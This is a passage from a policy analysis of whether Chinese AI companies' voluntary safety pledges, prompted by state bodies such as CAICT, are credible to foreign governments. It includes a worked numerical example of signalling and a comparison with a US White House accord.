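In Fearon's terms, the companies have tied their hands, but the audience that can punish them for breaking their promises is a ministry rather than voters. A foreign government can't observe the ministry's dealings with them, so it won't know whether an official in Beijing has privately told a company to run the tests it promised.

There is some evidence that state involvement makes the promises more believable. Most signatories of the December pledge disclosed something when CAICT, a state-affiliated institute, asked, while none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments published a framework on time. But this comparison overstates CAICT's influence, because it asked companies to describe what they already do, which is much easier than saying what would make them cancel a model, as the Seoul commitments required.

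CAICT has also been reluctant to embarrass companies. In the first round of its safety benchmark, in early 2024, it put 7,343 questions to eight models and published the scores without saying which model got which score, so a company's public reputation did not suffer if its model did badly.

### What happened after the 2019 pledge

Singer also cites a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and produced a self-discipline pledge for the AI industry. He writes that these recommendations formed the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. If the December pledge is also going to become law, a sensible company will start complying early.

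The pledge came before the rules, but its text matches them poorly. The 2019 draft, in New America's translation, has 18 short articles. It would commit companies to treating people fairly, protecting privacy, explaining how their systems reach decisions and making sure that a human can promptly take over. Another article commits them to obeying the law, which they were already required to do. The draft doesn't mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes, and it contains no penalties.

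The deepfake rules require companies to label synthetic content conspicuously, and according to Carnegie Endowment (2023), information control is a central goal of the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The draft pledge doesn't mention labels or discuss online content at all. It shares some general ideas with later regulation, such as transparency and special care for children's data, but those were common in AI ethics documents worldwide by 2019.

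The rules had other plausible origins. The Carnegie Endowment attributes their shape to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) points to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and "corporate thought leadership". Regulators can respond to an app scandal with a new rule whether or not anyone has already signed a pledge.

These accounts are consistent with a weaker version of Singer's claim, in which the pledge was an early sign of regulation but not a cause of it. CAICT's officials are bureaucrats who work closely with companies, and their working groups' recommendations may have been more specific than the pledge. The same people could easily have contributed to the pledge and later to the rules.

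An early sign of binding rules would still be useful to a foreign government if it were reliable, but one case can't show that it is, especially when the alliance produces so much. According to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), the alliance produced 58 technical specifications and 13 research reports in 2025 alone, and few of them are likely to become law. In October 2023 the alliance announced a project to write a guide to aligning AI with human values. A year later, Elmgren and Guest couldn't find any results from it. Anyone who looks only at the pledge that came before binding rules will overestimate how often the alliance's work leads to them.

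It is also too early to say that the December pledge has failed as a forecast. Two to three years passed between the 2019 draft and the rules, and the December pledge will not be three years old until the end of 2027. Beijing has shown signs of wanting more regulation. Singer and colleagues report that the official summary of a Politburo study session in April 2025 called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. According to MIRI, Xi repeated nearly the same list in Shanghai in July 2026 and added laws and regulations.

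Two months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He wouldn't need to ask for this if the system the Politburo wanted 17 months earlier were already working. As minister of state security, he may also be thinking more about spies and sabotage than about a model that helps an amateur make a virus.

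If the 2019 pattern repeats, the new rules will cover whatever worries officials at the time, which may overlap only partly with what the 17 companies promised.

### Signing because a ministry asked

A company that only wants to please the ministry has reason to sign the December pledge whatever it intends, but how hard officials pushed is unclear. The alliance had 1,439 members by 2026, and only 22 companies had signed by that January, so CAICT evidently didn't try to sign up everyone. The small number of signatories is weaker evidence of free choice than it looks, because most members don't build advanced models. It would help to know how many companies CAICT invited. The signatures would be much stronger evidence of each company's intentions if CAICT had asked 60 companies and 38 had declined than if it had asked 22 and all had accepted. CAICT could settle the matter by publishing the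 list of companies it invited, though those that declined might object.

Chinese companies seem to expect foreigners to distrust their ties to the state. Graylin and colleagues report that both central and local governments want to own shares in AI start-ups, but that start-ups planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can count against them there.

The alliance's connections will also worry a foreign defence ministry. Elmgren and Guest found that almost all of the guiding experts in its working group on the ethics of science and technology came from universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military. This group is separate from the one that handles AI safety, and an expert at such a university can give good advice about ethics. But an American official who already suspects Zhipu of helping the military won't find the alliance's involvement reassuring.

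### A seat at the table

The state may also have aims for the pledges that have little to do with the companies. The best evidence is the history of CnAISDA, the association whose members launched the July 2025 version of the pledge.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China wasn't among the network's ten members, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that one reason was that China had no such institute. Three months later, CnAISDA debuted alongside the Paris summit as China's equivalent. Its website was only in English, and many of the links didn't work.

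Singer and colleagues studied the new association, CnAISDA, through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA also did no testing, though some of its members did. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in global discussions.

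AI Frontiers reports that someone from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, publicly confirmed the official support. The name also suits two audiences, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

Many of the people involved are clearly sincere. Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who helped build CnAISDA, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". But a government that wants to be included in foreign meetings has good reason to send people whom foreigners will believe, so Yao's sincerity is poor evidence that the party is sincere. His sincerity may matter more in the long run, because a scientist who represents China abroad gains influence at home. Singer and colleagues thought that the Politburo's warning in April 2025 might partly reflect such influence.

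The association was more active by July 2026, when it held a closed-door workshop at the Shanghai AI conference for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes talks on safety benchmarks and on a scheme for rating how mature safety capabilities are. Yao named misuse, loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main dangers. The association said it would promote research on testing, develop standards and strengthen exchanges abroad while "representing China". The institute's account mentions no staff or budget for these plans.

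Paul Triolo, who contributed to the Asia Society report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. Beijing often spreads a task across overlapping organisations, as it has with semiconductors and quantum technology. Triolo sees the safety network becoming more specialised and capable. He singles out the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which knows how to test advanced models because it trains them.

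The main weakness of this arrangement, according to Triolo, is that there is little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release, or that its results automatically affect what regulators approve. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those companies' models. State support has given Chinese safety experts better access to foreign governments than to unreleased Chinese models.

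Beijing's ambitions go beyond safety meetings. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its members. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts who spoke to Reuters thought China wanted to become a rule-maker for developing countries. Graylin accepts that China means to compete with other institutions, but he thinks the organisation's work, mostly training and access to computing power, could fit the United Nations' plans.

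The promises can be true even if China backs them to gain influence. If China wants other countries to adopt its rules, a disaster caused by a company that signed a Chinese safety pledge would embarrass it, so officials have a reason to prevent one. But this reason is stronger for failures that people can see. At a UN meeting in Geneva that month, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments ranked building their own AI capacity first. A government that joined the Shanghai organisation for its training courses is unlikely to ask whether DeepSeek skipped testing a model for biological weapons risks.

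### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much state enforcement it would take to make up for companies signing commitments they don't intend to keep.

Suppose there are 100 AI companies. Forty are sincere and always keep their word. The other 60 are insincere and keep a promise only if the state forces them to. When nobody prompts them, 95% of the sincere companies and 40% of the insincere ones sign a safety pledge. When a state body asks, 95% of the sincere companies still sign, but so do 85% of the insincere ones.

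| | Companies sign unprompted | A state body asks them to sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere signatories | 40 × 95% = 38 | 40 × 95% = 38 |
| Insincere signatories | 60 × 40% = 24 | 60 × 85% = 51 |
| All signatories | 62 | 89 |
| Chance that a signatory is sincere | 38 ÷ 62 = 61% | 38 ÷ 89 = 43% |

Before anyone signs, a foreign government would put the chance that a given company is sincere at 40%. An unprompted signature would raise this to 61%. A signature that a state body asked for would raise it to only 43%, so the foreign government would learn almost nothing about the company's sincerity.

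But the state can also make insincere companies comply. Let *c* be the share of insincere signatories that it forces to keep the promise. The expected share of signatories that comply is then (38 + 51*c*) ÷ 89. For state coordination to do better than the unprompted pledge, this has to exceed 38 ÷ 62:

(38 + 51*c*) ÷ 89 > 38 ÷ 62

38 + 51*c* > 54.5

*c* > 16.5 ÷ 51, or about 32%

The state therefore has to make about a third of the insincere signatories comply, or 17 of the 51. If it makes only five comply, 43 of the 89 signatories (48%) keep their word, and a foreign official deciding whether to trust one particular company would be better off relying on the unprompted list.

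An official who cares about the total amount of danger might still favor state involvement. It raises the number of companies that keep the promise from 38 to 43 by adding the five reluctant ones, so more companies behave safely even though each signature is weaker evidence.

The example favors unprompted pledges by assuming that sincere companies always keep their promises. The three Chinese Seoul signatories joined without an invitation from their own ministry, as far as anyone knows, and none of them met the deadline. If real unprompted pledges are this unreliable, the figure that state-prompted pledges must exceed to be more believable is well below 32%.

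It also assumes that state involvement never makes a sincere company behave worse. Graylin reports that local leaders in China are consistently judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. They give start-ups offices, some computing power and introductions. Leaders who want a successful launch before the end of the year may not welcome another month of testing. If this pressure led five of the 38 sincere signatories to break the promise, the state would have to make 22 insincere ones comply instead of 17.

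### Which promises would Beijing enforce?

The 32% threshold applies to each promise separately, because officials can enforce one strictly and neglect another. Suppose they make 41 of the 51 insincere signatories protect their data but get only three to test for weapons risks. With the 38 sincere signatories included, 79 of the 89 keep the data promise (89%) and 41 keep the weapons promise (46%). The figure for an unprompted pledge is 61%, so in this example state backing makes the data promise much more believable and the weapons promise less so.

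Graylin's findings from the Shanghai conference of July 2026 suggest that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. He reports that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information, and that chemical, biological or nuclear misuse received relatively little attention. He also found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

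Graylin's account is based on his own conversations with people he doesn't name, and his word "generally" allows for exceptions such as Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. Triolo went to the same conference and came away more hopeful. He thinks the meaning of *anquan* is beginning to widen, and he quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, while Graylin was describing companies and their regulators, which makes his account more relevant to judging company promises.

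A company that treats safety as a compliance obligation will still take the precautions the rules require. An obligation can even be more dependable than enthusiasm, which may fade when a rival releases a better model. But such a company will do no more than the rules require, so its promises are about as good as those rules.

The table gives a rough judgement of how Beijing's interests bear on the main promises.

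| Promise | Why Beijing might enforce it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect data and infrastructure | Leaks and break-ins threaten the state as well as the company | Inspections take time and skill |
| Red-team models before release | It already requires tests for forbidden content | Weapons tests get less attention from regulators |
| Take safety measures for open-source models | It may want to keep the best models out of foreign hands | Open models win users and influence abroad |
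| Tell the public about risks | Openness improves China's reputation | Bad results embarrass companies and officials |
| Study loss of control | Xi has called for measures to prevent it | Most laboratories don't treat it as urgent |

CAICT's benchmark shows how a promise can mean less than a foreign reader expects. A 2024 category called "bottom lines and red lines" covered politically sensitive and illegal content, according to Elmgren and Guest, although its name sounds like the thresholds in the Seoul Commitments. Other parts of the benchmark were closer to foreign concerns. The first round included questions about dangerous chemicals and checked models for "anti-human" tendencies.

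Testing models for weapons risks is probably the promise that Beijing is most likely to enforce next. Criminals could use a Chinese model against China, so Beijing and foreign governments both have an interest in this testing. Graylin expects proposals about malicious use in hacking, biology and chemistry to do better in Beijing than proposals about losing control of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials with that view might readily require another test, but they would probably be slower to order a company to abandon a model.

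Open-source releases are harder to predict. In July 2026, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced models, after meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access. But leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to keep their models closed. Perhaps these leaders had not yet heard about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned controls were narrower than the reports implied.

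If the controls do come, Alibaba or DeepSeek might hold back a model that is very good at hacking. An outsider couldn't tell whether the company did so for safety or to keep a valuable technology in China. Either way, foreign governments would have one less dangerous model available for download, but they would have learned little about the company.

### A pledge arranged by the White House

The American government has since arranged its own pledge. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally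 binding".

The problem of motives is much the same in the United States as in China. A company that sells to the American government, or hopes to avoid new regulation, has good reason to sign what the president asks it to sign. Refusing is probably easier in the United States, where companies can argue with the government in public, but the June directive against AI companies that restrict government use shows that refusing can still have consequences.

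The accord's advantage over the December pledge is the external auditor. The Chinese companies accepted oversight by "all stakeholders", which makes nobody in particular responsible for checking. Agreeing to an external auditor would come closer to a costly signal if the auditor could see unreleased models and publish bad news, because that could hurt a careless company. It would add very little if the company could choose, pay and silence the auditor. A Chinese official who wants to know whether OpenAI means what it signed should wait for the first audit report and see whether it contains anything OpenAI would have preferred to keep quiet.
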